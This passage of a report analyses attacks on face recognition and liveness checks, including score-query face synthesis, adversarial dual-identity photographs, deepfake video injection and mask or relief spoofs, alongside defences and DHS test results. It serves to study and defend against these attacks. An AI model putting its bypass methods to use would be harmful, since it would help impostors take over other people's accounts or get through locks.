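The attack transfers poorly to faces that are rare in training data, as the third column shows. Most people in FairFace are not white, while the public collections used to train face networks contain mostly white people. Separately trained networks seem to differ more in where they place such faces, so an attacker who relies on transfer alone almost never succeeds, but the 100 scores make up for this.

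On Tencent's service, the attack succeeded with 56 to 82 percent of the Labeled Faces in the Wild photographs at the lower of two thresholds, depending on the attribute. For one attribute, it succeeded more often without queries, at 92 percent.

These rates may be higher than a real attacker would achieve, because the service compared each computed face with the same photograph the attackers had used to make it. A lock would compare it with a different photograph. Kim and colleagues also tested second photographs of 500 celebrities, but the published figures are identical to those for the first photographs, so it remains unclear how much the rates would drop.

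The group also tried the method on three dating apps. They computed strangers' faces that matched their own selfies, uploaded these as profile pictures, and then passed the apps' live face checks as themselves. The apps gave the false profiles verification badges, although the attack was only partly effective on one app. Liveness detection could not have stopped the attack, because a living person was in front of the camera. The false picture was the one on file, as in the attacks on enrolment.

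A service could defend against the attack by returning only "accept" or "reject". Kim and colleagues say this might conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions, though an explanation doesn't obviously require an exact score. Adding noise to the scores would also weaken the attack, but would make the system somewhat less accurate.

A stricter threshold also works if the network can still recognise genuine users. The group trained a prototype network to work at such a threshold, and only 3 to 16 percent of computed faces matched their targets, compared with 97 to 100 percent on two ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks resisted the query attack completely, but at the thresholds tested they recognised only 13 to 52 percent of genuine pairs, too few to be usable in a lock.

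### A staff photograph with two identities

*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang, 2025) describes an attack on office door systems that uses a computed photograph. Some employers let staff send in a photograph for the door system, and an administrator uploads it. In Huang's scenario, an employee sends one with faint noise that makes it match both the employee and an accomplice. The result resembles UniID's poisoned template, but nobody has to wear a patch or stand in front of a camera.

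A neural network computes the noise. Its training rewards similarity to the second person and penalises visible changes. Huang added a reward for similarity to the person in the original picture. This lowered similarity to the second person by two to three points but raised similarity to the original person by six to nine.

Huang tested the method on combinations of 10 faces with 100 others. The thresholds allowed one false accept in 10,000, the same as NIST's limit for logging in.

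| Service | Matches the second person | Matches both people |
|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 79.3% | 62.1% |
| Tencent | 76.5% | 58.4% |
| Face++ | 89.8% | 68.3% |

The last column matters for this scenario because both people have to get through the door. The figure in that column rises to between 80 and 90 percent at thresholds ten times more lenient. The attack often failed when the two people differed in gender or skin colour.

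It is less certain that the photograph would get past the administrator. Huang measured how visible the noise was with image-similarity formulas rather than by asking people. The method also adds the noise to the accomplice's photograph, so an administrator who knows the employee would see the wrong person. Huang recommends taking the picture live during registration, much as NIST advises for passports.

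### Video that never passes through a lens

An attacker can use a false video in two ways. Holding a screen up to the camera is a presentation attack, and the screen leaves traces in the picture, such as its edges or a reflection of the room. If $v$ is the video, $S$ the screen's effect on it and $C$ the camera's, the app receives

$$C(S(v))$$

In an injection attack, software passes the video $v$ off as the camera's output, so the app receives $v$ itself. Even a perfect test for screens would not detect the attack, because it doesn't use a screen.

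An injected video may also lack traces of a real camera, such as sensor noise. An employee of a large Chinese bank told China National Radio that the bank's remote check examines this noise along with lighting, texture and depth (马, 于 and 王, 2026, *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*). Such tests could catch careless fakes, but an attacker can presumably add realistic noise to a video.

Injection is a particular problem for remote checks because the user controls the device. A door terminal or delivery robot has a built-in camera, so an attacker would have to open the machine or take over its software. But a banking app runs on the customer's own phone, so if the customer is an attacker, they may control everything between the lens and the app.

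### Why a nod proves less than it did

Many apps ask the user to nod, blink or turn their head. A photograph can't do this, and a recording of the victim will show the right movements only by luck. If an app asks for three different movements out of four in random order, there are 24 possible requests, and a recording of one sequence matches only one. Singh's login system for a small robot rejected recorded videos for this reason.

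The protection depends on the attacker having only existing footage. With a program that can animate a photograph quickly and convincingly enough, the attacker can produce any of the 24 sequences without relying on luck.

In 崔's 2026 *Science and Technology Daily* article, *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*, Wei Jiaqi, an expert at a Chinese security company, says that AI can now do this from a single photograph. Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told 马 and colleagues that generated video also performs well on tests that flash coloured light at the face. Neither expert gave a success rate. Faking random reflections in real time seems harder than faking a nod, since the light has to fall correctly on the nose and cheeks, so the two tests may not have weakened equally.

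### Cases reported in 2026

In October 2026, Chinese media reported a case published by the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. According to 马 and colleagues, two people obtained strangers' phone numbers, profile photographs and identity details from a foreign social network. They generated videos of the faces making the required movements and used phone software to supply these in place of the camera's picture, which let them log in to the victims' accounts on a shopping platform. They sold delivery addresses and the contents of shopping baskets, and charged other people for false identity checks.

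上观新闻's *人民锐评：“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026), a commentary on the case, puts the number of accounts at nearly 30. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts. At first instance, the court ruled that the two had infringed many people's rights over their personal information and harmed the public interest. Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant at the court, said that someone who passes the face check may take over the account and the money in it, a danger beyond leaked data.

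The Hangzhou case is stronger evidence of real harm than most of the experiments described so far, because the attackers impersonated specific people on a working service without their cooperation. However, the service was a shopping platform, and a bank that runs more checks may be harder to fool.

Tools for injecting video are also spreading. Okunytė reported in *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (26 August 2026) that researchers at the news site Cybernews had found a toolkit that makes false photographs and videos appear to come from a phone's live camera. An attacker with such a toolkit needs less skill, but its existence doesn't show how many identity checks it can defeat.

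Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, described two experiments at the RSAC conference in San Francisco in March 2026. In the first, he opened a bank account under a false identity. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026*, he altered an identity document and injected a generated video to pass the liveness check. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's own news site, reports that he then closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked the method.

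Moore used an invented face, so he did not impersonate an existing customer. He also supplied both the document and the video, so he could easily make them match. A real bank's liveness check accepted his injected video, but the experiment doesn't show that he could have entered someone else's account.

For the second experiment, Moore put himself on a watchlist at a London railway station and walked through while software replaced his face with Tom Cruise's in the camera feed. The system did not recognise him. This was mainly a dodging attack, and it required access to the feed, which an ordinary passer-by would not have. The two accounts differ on what an operator would have seen. WeLiveSecurity mentions the actor's face, while Biometric Update reports that the picture looked normal to human operators.

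Laskov (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*, that Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo had spent eight months examining eight banking and financial apps and five software kits that add face or other biometric checks to Android apps. They found at least one way past the checks in every app and every kit.

Eight failures out of eight suggest that the problem is common. If the apps were a random sample, at least 69 percent of similar apps would be vulnerable, at 95 percent confidence. But the researchers may have picked apps they expected to be weak, and several apps may share the same kit. Laskov doesn't give success rates or explain what each bypass required. A bypass that works only on a phone the attacker has modified is still serious for a remote check, since the attacker can choose the phone.

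### Proof that a camera took the picture

One response to injection is to check where the video came from, whatever it shows. A camera or protected chip in the phone can sign its pictures with a secret key:

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_q\big(H(v,n)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the video, $n$ is a random number that the server has just sent, and $H$ computes a short fingerprint of both. The phone signs the fingerprint with the key $q$, which apps cannot read, and the server verifies the signature $\sigma$. Changing one pixel changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. An old recording fails because its signature was made with an old random number. Apple's signed sensor data and the stricter mode of Windows Hello serve a similar purpose.

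*安全摄像头的探索与实践* (张, 2024), a presentation for IIFAA, proposed secure cameras as a defence against injected deepfake video. IIFAA is an industry alliance that Ant Group and other Chinese companies founded in 2015. More than 1.6 billion phones support its existing identity specification, so the alliance could spread a camera standard widely, though those phones don't necessarily have secure cameras already.

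A signature shows only that the picture came from the camera. If an attacker holds a screen in front of a genuine camera, the phone will still sign the picture. But signing forces the attacker back to a presentation attack, which liveness detection may catch, so a system needs both defences.

The signature must also come from a device that nobody has tampered with. Zhang Xiaohan told 马 and colleagues that cheap phones, and phones whose owners have removed the maker's restrictions, cannot guarantee this. A bank could refuse such phones, but it would turn away some honest customers, many of whom presumably cannot afford a newer model.

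### Detecting injected video and testing the detectors

If a service cannot verify where a device's pictures come from, it can look for signs of injection. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) trained a program on technical data recorded during users' sessions to tell real cameras from software that imitates them. The program relies on how the camera behaves rather than how the picture looks, and they report that it identified injection attempts effectively.

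With this approach, a more realistic face doesn't help the attacker. But the technical data also comes from the attacker's device, and better software could imitate a real camera's behaviour more closely. The detector would then need retraining.

Because attacks are rare, false alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a bank handles a million logins, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine users. The detector would catch 99 attacks and flag about 10,000 genuine users. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, so the bank could not simply block everyone it flags. Zhang Xiaohan also points out that it is hardly practical for a server to run its most elaborate checks on every request.

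Buyers need a way to compare such detectors. Tests for photographs, screens and masks don't provide one, because the tester presents every fake to a real camera. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, specifically covers injection attacks, and the international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on their own standard. In China, *虚假数字人脸检测金融应用技术规范* (2024), a specification from the industry group 中关村金融科技产业发展联盟, covers the detection of false digital faces in finance.

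Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported on 6 October that a product from the identity company Idemia Public Security had stopped every injection attack tried by BixeLab, a testing laboratory. As with the medicine robot's error-free trials, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. Even if 1,000 attacks had all failed, the true success rate could still be 0.3 percent. Who pays for an evaluation also matters, because a company that commissions its own test may be able to keep a poor result private.

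Even a large test covers only the attacks that the laboratory knows. Wei Jiaqi told 崔 that evaluations should include the newest video generators, unfamiliar forgeries and combinations of several attacks. A laboratory that tested only with last year's fakes could pass a product that this year's fakes would defeat. Borgogno and Bernardo's results point to a further limit, because an attacker will look for any way around a face check, including bypassing the detector.

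## Liveness detection and how it is tested

A face recognition network accepts a good photograph of the right person, so most devices and services rely on liveness detection to stop photographs, screens and masks. Each detection method looks for a cue, a property that a living face has and a fake usually lacks. A fake that also has this property can fool the method, so the choice of cue largely determines which attacks a detector can stop.

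### Cues, and the fakes that share them

The cheapest detectors examine the texture and colour of a single ordinary picture. Printing leaves small dots and a narrower range of colours than skin has. A picture of a screen often contains moiré, wavy bands that appear because the screen's pixels don't line up with the camera's. Andavolu and Vaddepaty (2026), in *Hybrid Face Spoof Detection Using Xception, Histogram of Oriented Gradients*, look for such traces partly by measuring edges. If the brightness at a pixel changes by $G_x$ from left to right and by $G_y$ from top to bottom, the strength and direction of the edge are

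$$M=\sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2},\qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{G_y}{G_x}$$

Brightness changes of 3 horizontally and 4 vertically, for example, give an edge of strength 5 at about 53 degrees. The program tallies edge directions in eight-by-eight-pixel squares, where the regular dots of a print can produce a different tally from skin. It adds a count of colours and 2,048 numbers from a general image recognition network, and a classifier then combines all 48,896 numbers. A sharper print or screen leaves fainter traces, while a good silicone mask or injected video has neither print dots nor moiré.

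A liveness check is active if it requires the user to do something and passive if it doesn't. Paravision's *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* gives blinking and turning the head as examples. An attacker wearing a mask can do both, and a generated video can show both, as in the Hangzhou case. The lip-motion check that uses sound is harder to pass with a video.

A phone can also flash random colours on its screen and check that the face reflects them in the right order. Four colours and six flashes allow $4^6=4{,}096$ sequences, so an old recording would almost never show the right one. A paper photograph also reflects the colours, so the software has to check that they fall differently on the nose and the cheeks, as they would on a three-dimensional face. A mask can pass this test if its surface reflects light much as skin does. Bright daylight can make the reflected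 colours too faint to detect.

Depth cameras reject flat pictures, and infrared cameras reject screens. A solid mask has depth, and it also looks right in infrared if its material resembles skin at those wavelengths. The 3D-printed reliefs of Yang and colleagues got past devices with both kinds of sensor. A false camera like the one Tsarfati described for Windows Hello can supply an infrared picture with no face in front of it.

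Liveness detection can also check for a pulse, which is harder to fake with a mask. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, which then absorbs slightly more green light, so the face darkens too slightly to see. Software can detect the change by averaging many pixels. If random noise shifts each pixel by about 2 brightness levels, the average of $N$ independent pixels varies by only $2/\sqrt N$, or 0.02 levels for 10,000 pixels, so a pulse of 0.2 levels would stand out clearly. The camera has to record several heartbeats, so the check takes a few seconds, and head movement or flickering light can hide the rhythm. A thick mask hides the wearer's pulse, but a good video of the victim may contain the victim's pulse.

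### Two error rates, and what a perfect score allows

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness detection, uses two error rates:

$$\text{APCER}_i=\frac{\text{attacks of kind } i \text{ accepted as live}}{\text{all attacks of kind } i}$$

$$\text{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine attempts refused as fake}}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

APCER is the attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER is the bona fide presentation classification error rate. The kind of attack, $i$, might be a printed photograph or a silicone mask. Testers report APCER separately for each kind because an overall rate depends on the mix of fakes they use. If a detector accepts none of 900 photographs and 50 of 100 masks, the overall rate is 5 percent, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will bring a mask and pass half the time.

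For a perfect score, the rule of $3/n$ used for the medicine robot approximates an exact calculation. If a fake passes with probability $p$, the chance that 150 independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^{150}$. The highest $p$ that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/150}\approx 0.02$$

A detector that stopped all 150 attacks in a test could still have a true error rate of up to about 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the attacks were split equally among six kinds of fake, with 25 of each, the limit for any one kind rises to about 11 percent. The test gives no limit for a kind that nobody tried. Repeating an attack 150 times with one mask is also weak evidence about other masks.

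Both rates describe the liveness check alone. They aren't directly comparable with Android's limits on fakes, which apply to the whole unlocking process, because a fake that passes the liveness check must still match the enrolled face.

### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested liveness detection in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, 661 volunteers took selfies on iPhones and Android phones. DHS chose six active and 15 passive systems, which it considered broadly representative of the state of the art. It tested the active systems with new attempts and the passive ones with material collected beforehand.

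The testers sorted the fakes into three classes. Facephi, a company that submitted a detector, lists prints and on-screen pictures in class A, and paper masks and on-screen video in class B. Class C contains fakes that need special equipment and a large investment.

DHS wanted systems to accept fewer than 3 percent of attacks and refuse fewer than 3 percent of genuine users. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but no active system met the limit for genuine users. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the active systems accepted between 41 and 94 percent of genuine users, with a median of 85 percent. They refused 9 percent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of people over 45. The worst passive system accepted 62 percent of genuine users, while the median one accepted all of them.

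The systems were less secure against better fakes. Of 12 combinations of an active system with an iPhone or Android phone, ten met the limit for class A attacks, but only six did for classes B and C. Some products failed even against simple fakes. One system misjudged 88 percent of screen and print attacks, although the median was 2 percent.

The testers made more than 1,200 attacks in all. If they had divided these equally among the six active systems, each would have faced about 200. A system that stopped all 200 could still have a true error rate of 1.5 percent for that mix of fakes.

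Face matching did better in the same programme. At a false accept rate of one in 10,000, nine of 16 matching systems rejected fewer than 1 percent of genuine pairs. However, impostors of the same demographic group as their victim succeeded ten times as often as random ones, so even an attacker without a fake can improve the odds by choosing a victim from their own group.

DHS followed RIVTD with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Its liveness phase covered high-resolution photographs, displays and face masks, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems met the limit on accepted attacks, but only one of 12 passive systems did. Two other passive systems came close. The table shows three of the better results.

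| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | active | 0% | about 6% |

DHS published the results without names. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Identy.io identified its own system, and Idemia did the same. A company with a poor result has little reason to identify itself, so the named products are probably better than average.

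Two active systems met RIVR's limit on refusing genuine users, whereas none had met the limit in RIVTD. This is weak evidence of progress because RIVR allowed 5 percent instead of 3, and Idemia's 4.8 percent would have failed the earlier test. Refusals also matter more when people use the check often. A 6 percent refusal rate is tolerable for someone opening a bank account, but an employee who used such a check ten times a day would fail it about three times in a working week.

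Results from another company, Aware, show why a separate figure for each kind of attack is useful. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system stopped every class C attack. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the limit on accepted attacks. Aware's must therefore have accepted too many of the simpler fakes in classes A and B, so an expensive fake isn't necessarily harder for every detector to recognise.

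None of these figures covers generated video. In September 2026, DHS extended RIVR to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, as Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. According to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026), the second round sets benchmarks for liveness and deepfake detection and uses tougher data. In the third round, DHS plans to publish results under the companies' names, including the poor results.

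Other independent testers include NIST, which evaluates passive detectors in the same programme that covers morphs, and the Center for Identification Technology Research, which organised a 2026 benchmark with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) reports a strong result in that benchmark for the identity company Mitek. Image benchmarks are fair comparisons because every detector judges the same fakes, but they show less about how a detector would work with a different camera.

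### Why new cameras and new fakes cause errors

A detector learns whatever separates live faces from fakes in its training pictures, and some of those differences depend on the camera. Print dots and moiré are close to the limit of what a camera can resolve. A phone that wasn't used for the training pictures may blur them when it removes noise, or sharpen real skin until it looks printed.

Suppose a detector accepts scores of 0.5 or more. On the camera used for training, live faces score 0.7 on average and prints 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the detector rejects about 2.3 percent of live faces and accepts about 2.3 percent of prints. A new phone then smooths its pictures more, which raises every score by 0.1. The detector now rejects almost no live faces, but it accepts about 16 percent of prints. A tester who looked only at user complaints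 would think the detector had improved.

The DHS tests found such differences between real phones. In RIVTD, a passive detector from the company ID R&D stopped every attack and met the limit for genuine users on both Android phones, but missed that limit on an iPhone 14, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. A manufacturer buying a detector for a door terminal or robot therefore can't rely on results from phones.

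Splitting images at random into training and test sets can hide a detector's poor performance in unfamiliar conditions. Andavolu and Vaddepaty set aside a random fifth of their images for testing. Such a split can put pictures from the same camera, or even of the same person, in both sets, and a high score then shows only that the detector works in familiar conditions. To find out how it handles a new camera, the researchers would have to keep every picture from that camera out of training.

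Liveness detectors can also fail on new kinds of fakes. A detector trained on paper and screens learns only how those differ from skin, and a silicone mask may not differ from skin in the same ways. Training on more materials helps, but an attacker can keep looking for one that the developer left out.

### A living person in a computed pattern

Liveness detection can stop some attacks that use adversarial glasses or a printed patch, but for a different reason than it stops photographs. The attacker is a live person who can nod on request and has a pulse, and most of their face has the right depth and texture. Only the glasses or patch could look wrong, for example because the patch is flat or its ink is visible in infrared.

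An attacker has to pass both checks, so the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{match})\times P(\text{live}\mid\text{match})$$

where the last term is the chance of passing as live among the attempts that match. For the computed reliefs of Yang and colleagues, on the device tested with 50 pairs, this gives $0.66\times0.70=0.46$. A photograph of the owner would match almost every time, but the median system in RIVTD accepted only about 2 percent of prints and screens, for a result of about $1\times0.02=0.02$. The two figures come from different products, so the comparison is rough. It does show how the obstacles change. Against a photograph, liveness detection provides nearly all the protection, while against a computed relief the matching network has to provide much of it.

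A determined attacker can also include the liveness detector in the computation. If $L$ is its score for how alive the face looks, the general formula for a perturbation becomes

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\Big[s\big(x+M\odot\delta,\;t\big)+\kappa\,L\big(x+M\odot\delta\big)\Big]$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight on looking alive. This requires a copy of the detector or a good substitute. Sharif and colleagues defeated their own detector of adversarial images in much the same way. Manufacturers can make such an attack harder by examining small areas of skin separately, or by refusing any face that is partly covered. The second rule would also turn away people who need glasses or a medical mask.

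### The IJCB 2025 challenge

Another defence looks for the perturbation instead of signs of life. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that tested this. In the detection track, teams built programs to tell altered face images from clean ones. In the resilience track, they built matching networks meant to keep working on altered images.

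The organisers supplied training images altered by ten attack methods. The final test used four methods, three of which were new to the teams, and contained 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. The organisers computed the adversarial noise on a public ArcFace network, so it had to transfer to the teams' networks. All the attacks were digital rather than printed or worn.

The table shows the results of the detection track, using the same two error rates as for liveness detection.

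| Entry | Altered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| Team-Roma | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.5% | 15.2% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

The last program flagged nothing, so it came first on false alarms but detected no altered images. This shows why neither rate means much alone. The winning program was a small neural network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, then added up its scores for all ten to decide whether an image was altered. BioLab's second entry used the same design with a different threshold and length of training. It raised about five times as many false alarms and detected hardly any more altered images.

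A grid of black lines drawn over the face, which a person would notice at once, was among the simplest alterations but the hardest to detect. Team-Roma's program scored an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one 99 percent of the time overall, but only 77 percent of the time for the grid, where guessing would give 50. The program had learned to detect faint computed noise, and none of the ten alteration methods used in its training resembled the grid.

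Crude alterations were also the most effective in the resilience track. One of them, called "most significant bit", changes the leading binary digit of a pixel's value, shifting the value by 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against three of the four entries, and its first row gives each network's equal error rate on clean images.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent, first entry | SaeidUCC |
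|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal error rate) | 4% | 13% | 39% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71% | 73% | 54% |
| Dodging, most significant bit | 82% | 100% | 95% |
| Dodging, noise in small patches | 41% | 28% | 41% |
| Dodging, noise computed at several scales | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| Impersonation, noise in small patches | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| Impersonation, noise computed at several scales | 6% | 11% | 47% |

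Team-Roma won by blurring each image before passing it to a FaceNet network. Computed noise often makes one pixel lighter and its neighbour darker, so blurring, which averages the two, cancels much of it. The black lines and large brightness changes are too strong for blurring to remove. Gradient Ascent used a more elaborate network to restore the image and did worse overall.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that current defences are largely ineffective against these crude alterations. This is a problem for a camera looking for a wanted person. It matters less for a lock, because the organisers tested the grid and the bit changes only as dodging attacks, which aim to prevent a match, and a lock that finds no match would probably stay shut.

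The low impersonation rates against Team-Roma also call for caution. Makers of printed patterns use smooth patches of colour, which a blur would probably weaken much less than it weakens fine digital noise. The networks were also far too inaccurate for a lock. At its equal error rate, Team-Roma's network would let in about 4 percent of strangers, roughly 400 times NIST's limit for logging in.

### Training the matcher on attacks

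SaeidUCC's network used adversarial training, the most widely studied way to make a recognition network itself more robust. The developer chooses the network's weights $w$ to solve

$$\min_w\;\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $y$ the person in it and $\ell$ the error. For each picture, the program searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the error most. It then adjusts the weights so that the network recognises the person despite the change, and repeats both steps with new pictures. If each search takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

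The network learns to ignore details that small changes can alter, but some of those details also help to tell people apart. In the extreme case, a network that gave every face the same embedding would be immune to any perturbation but could not recognise anyone. SaeidUCC's result somewhat resembles this case. Its equal error rate was 39 percent on clean images, so at that setting it would accept 39 percent of strangers without any attack. The computed noise may have added only about eight points, bringing the rate to 47 percent.

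This comparison doesn't precisely measure how much adversarial training worsens recognition, because the entries also differed in design and training data. Team-Roma, for example, started from a network already trained on a large public face collection. But the adversarially trained networks that withstood Kim and colleagues' query attack had a similar weakness, since they recognised too few genuine pairs for use in a lock.

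The protection also depends on which changes $\Delta$ the developer included, which is why Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik trained their model on partly covered faces to resist adversarial spectacles. Against that defence, Cohen and Sharif's printed glasses still worked in more than a third of infrared pictures. At that rate, an attacker would soon get through a door that allows several attempts, so the lock would need a limit on failures or another proof of identity.

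## Adding a second factor to the face

A system can ask for a second factor, such as a badge, a registered phone or a PIN, so that fooling the face check is not enough to open anything. This makes an attack harder if the system requires both checks, but if it accepts either one, the second factor gives the attacker another way in.

### Both checks or either one

Suppose an attacker fools a face check in 30 percent of attempts and a voice check in 10 percent. If the two outcomes are independent, the chances of getting in are

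$$P(\text{both})=0.3\times0.1=0.03,\qquad P(\text{either})=1-0.7\times0.9=0.37$$

A lock that requires both checks lets the attacker in 3 percent of the time, but one that accepts either check does so 37 percent of the time, more often than the face check alone.

In practice, the outcomes are often linked. Suppose the second factor is a registered phone, which one attacker in ten steals. The phone may hold hundreds of photographs of its owner, so a thief might fool the face check 80 percent of the time instead of the average 30. Then $0.1\times0.8$, or 8 percent of attackers, pass both checks, nearly three times the 3 percent expected if the outcomes were independent. Face and voice have a similar weakness, because one video of the victim speaking supplies both.

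Such links can have only a limited effect. If one check lets in 30 percent of attackers and the other lets in 10 percent, requiring both lets in at most 10 percent, while accepting either lets in at least 30 percent. Adding a required check therefore never makes an attack easier, unless the designer loosens the existing check to make up for the extra refusals.

Other systems combine the scores. If a face scores 0.90 and a voice 0.30, their average of 0.60 passes a threshold of 0.55, although the voice would have failed by itself. A patent for a service robot, *Human Identification System by Fusion of Face Recognition and Speaker Recognition*, lets the robot use one result alone if only that result has high enough confidence. The robot merges the two results only if both meet the confidence requirement. This helps in a noisy room or in poor light, but an attacker with a convincing fake face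 could avoid the voice check by staying silent. Requiring high confidence is also weak protection against computed patterns, since the printed glasses of 2016 made a classifier identify a researcher as John Malkovich with almost total confidence. The patent's abstract gives no error rates or attack tests.

### A delivery robot that checks a PIN, a voice and a face

Wang, Gope and Cheng (2022), in *An AI-Driven Secure and Intelligent Robotic Delivery System*, describe a more complete design, which they ran on a TurtleBot3, a small research robot. When the robot arrives, it records the customer saying a four-digit PIN, with three tries allowed. If the PIN is right, the robot compares the voice in the recording and a picture of the speaker's face with the customer's stored templates. In the standard setting, either match opens the compartment.

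Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of 99.23 percent for the face network and 96.98 percent for the voice network, and calculated how often the robot would accept the right customer under each rule. The last column of the table adds a rough estimate of how often it would accept a stranger who already knows the PIN. This estimate assumes that each network is wrong about strangers as often as about customers, and that the two networks' mistakes are independent.

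| Rule after the PIN | Right customer accepted | Stranger accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 99.23% | 0.77% |
| Voice only | 96.98% | 3.02% |
| Either | 99.98% | 3.77% |
| Both | 96.23% | 0.02% |

The either-one rule, which accepts anyone who passes either check, has the highest accuracy for customers but is the worst at keeping strangers out. Wang and colleagues called it "not safe enough", because an attacker needs to defeat only one of the two checks. Requiring both would make the robot refuse about one rightful customer in 27.

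The paper's calculation for the PIN is too optimistic. The speech program recognised 96.42 percent of single spoken digits, but the paper uses this figure for the whole PIN and concludes that three tries almost never fail. If errors are independent, the program gets all four digits right only about 86 percent of the time, and one customer in 400 fails all three tries, rather than the one in 22,000 that the paper's calculation implies. The true failure rate may be even higher because, as the paper acknowledges, a customer's accent can cause the same error every time.

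Saying the PIN aloud also reveals it to anyone nearby. If the robot mishears the customer, a bystander could repeat the number. The paper does not describe a liveness check, so under the either-one rule the bystander might need only a photograph of the customer. Wang and colleagues expected the random PIN to make voice recordings useless, but voice-imitation software can produce any four digits.

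All the error rates come from public collections of faces and speech. Nobody tried to fool the robot with a photograph, a mask or a recording.

*Privacy-preserving Robotic-based Multi-factor Authentication Scheme for Secure Automated Delivery System* (Yang, Pasikhani and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design for the same kind of robot, which opens only if the code, the voice and the face are all correct. The server and the customer share a long key. For each delivery, the server sends the customer a random set of positions in the key, and the customer reads out the six characters at those positions as the code.

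Yang and colleagues tested only digital attacks. They added computed noise to pictures and recordings using five standard methods, which raised the equal error rate to between 20 and 38 percent. They then trained a neural network to reconstruct a cleaner face and voice from the altered ones before the comparison. This defence lowered the rate to between 11 and 16 percent. At the equal-error threshold, the robot would still accept at least one impostor comparison in ten, so the code has to provide much of the protection.

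The defence might do worse against a better-informed attacker. The attacker defined in the paper can use the face and voice networks to compute the noise but does not have the network that removes it. Sharif and colleagues' detector of adversarial images failed against attackers who had a copy of it. Nobody tested a pattern worn in front of the robot's camera. Yang and colleagues used two programs to check their encrypted messages for flaws, but these proofs don't cover a fake face.

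### Hospital robots that ignore the face

Some commercial robots avoid these attacks by not using the face. United Robotics Group's *uLog Locker* has two locked compartments for items such as medicines and laboratory samples. The recipient holds a short-range NFC card or a QR code up to the display, and the robot opens the compartment and records the removal. A hospital robot from the Chinese company UBTECH requires an assigned radio badge or a password to open its drawers.

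Photographs, masks and generated video do not work against these locks. A hospital can also cancel a lost badge, which it cannot do with a face. But a colleague can borrow a badge, and anyone who photographs a QR code may be able to use it unless it expires. Wang and colleagues rejected a QR code as the only check for this reason, although Yang, Gope and colleagues had used one on an earlier TurtleBot3. Both hospital robots accept either of two proofs, so an attacker can choose the easier one.

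Neither maker reports testing its system against attacks. The record of removals may deter staff from theft, but it identifies only the badge's owner, who may not be the person who used it. For controlled drugs, a hospital could require both the badge and a face match. A thief would then need the badge and a way to fool the face match, such as a good photograph.

### What NIST, Android and Apple require

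NIST's current guidelines allow biometrics, such as face recognition, only together with a physical authenticator, something the user has. A common arrangement is a phone that holds a secret key and uses it only after recognising its owner's face. The server checks only whether the right phone used the key, so it doesn't need to check the face.

This rule works best against remote attackers. The two people in the Hangzhou case had their victims' photographs and personal details but, as far as the reports show, not their phones. A platform that required a registered phone would probably have kept them out. The rule protects less against a thief who has the phone, because only the face check remains, and a printed photo unlocked most of the Android phones in recent consumer tests.

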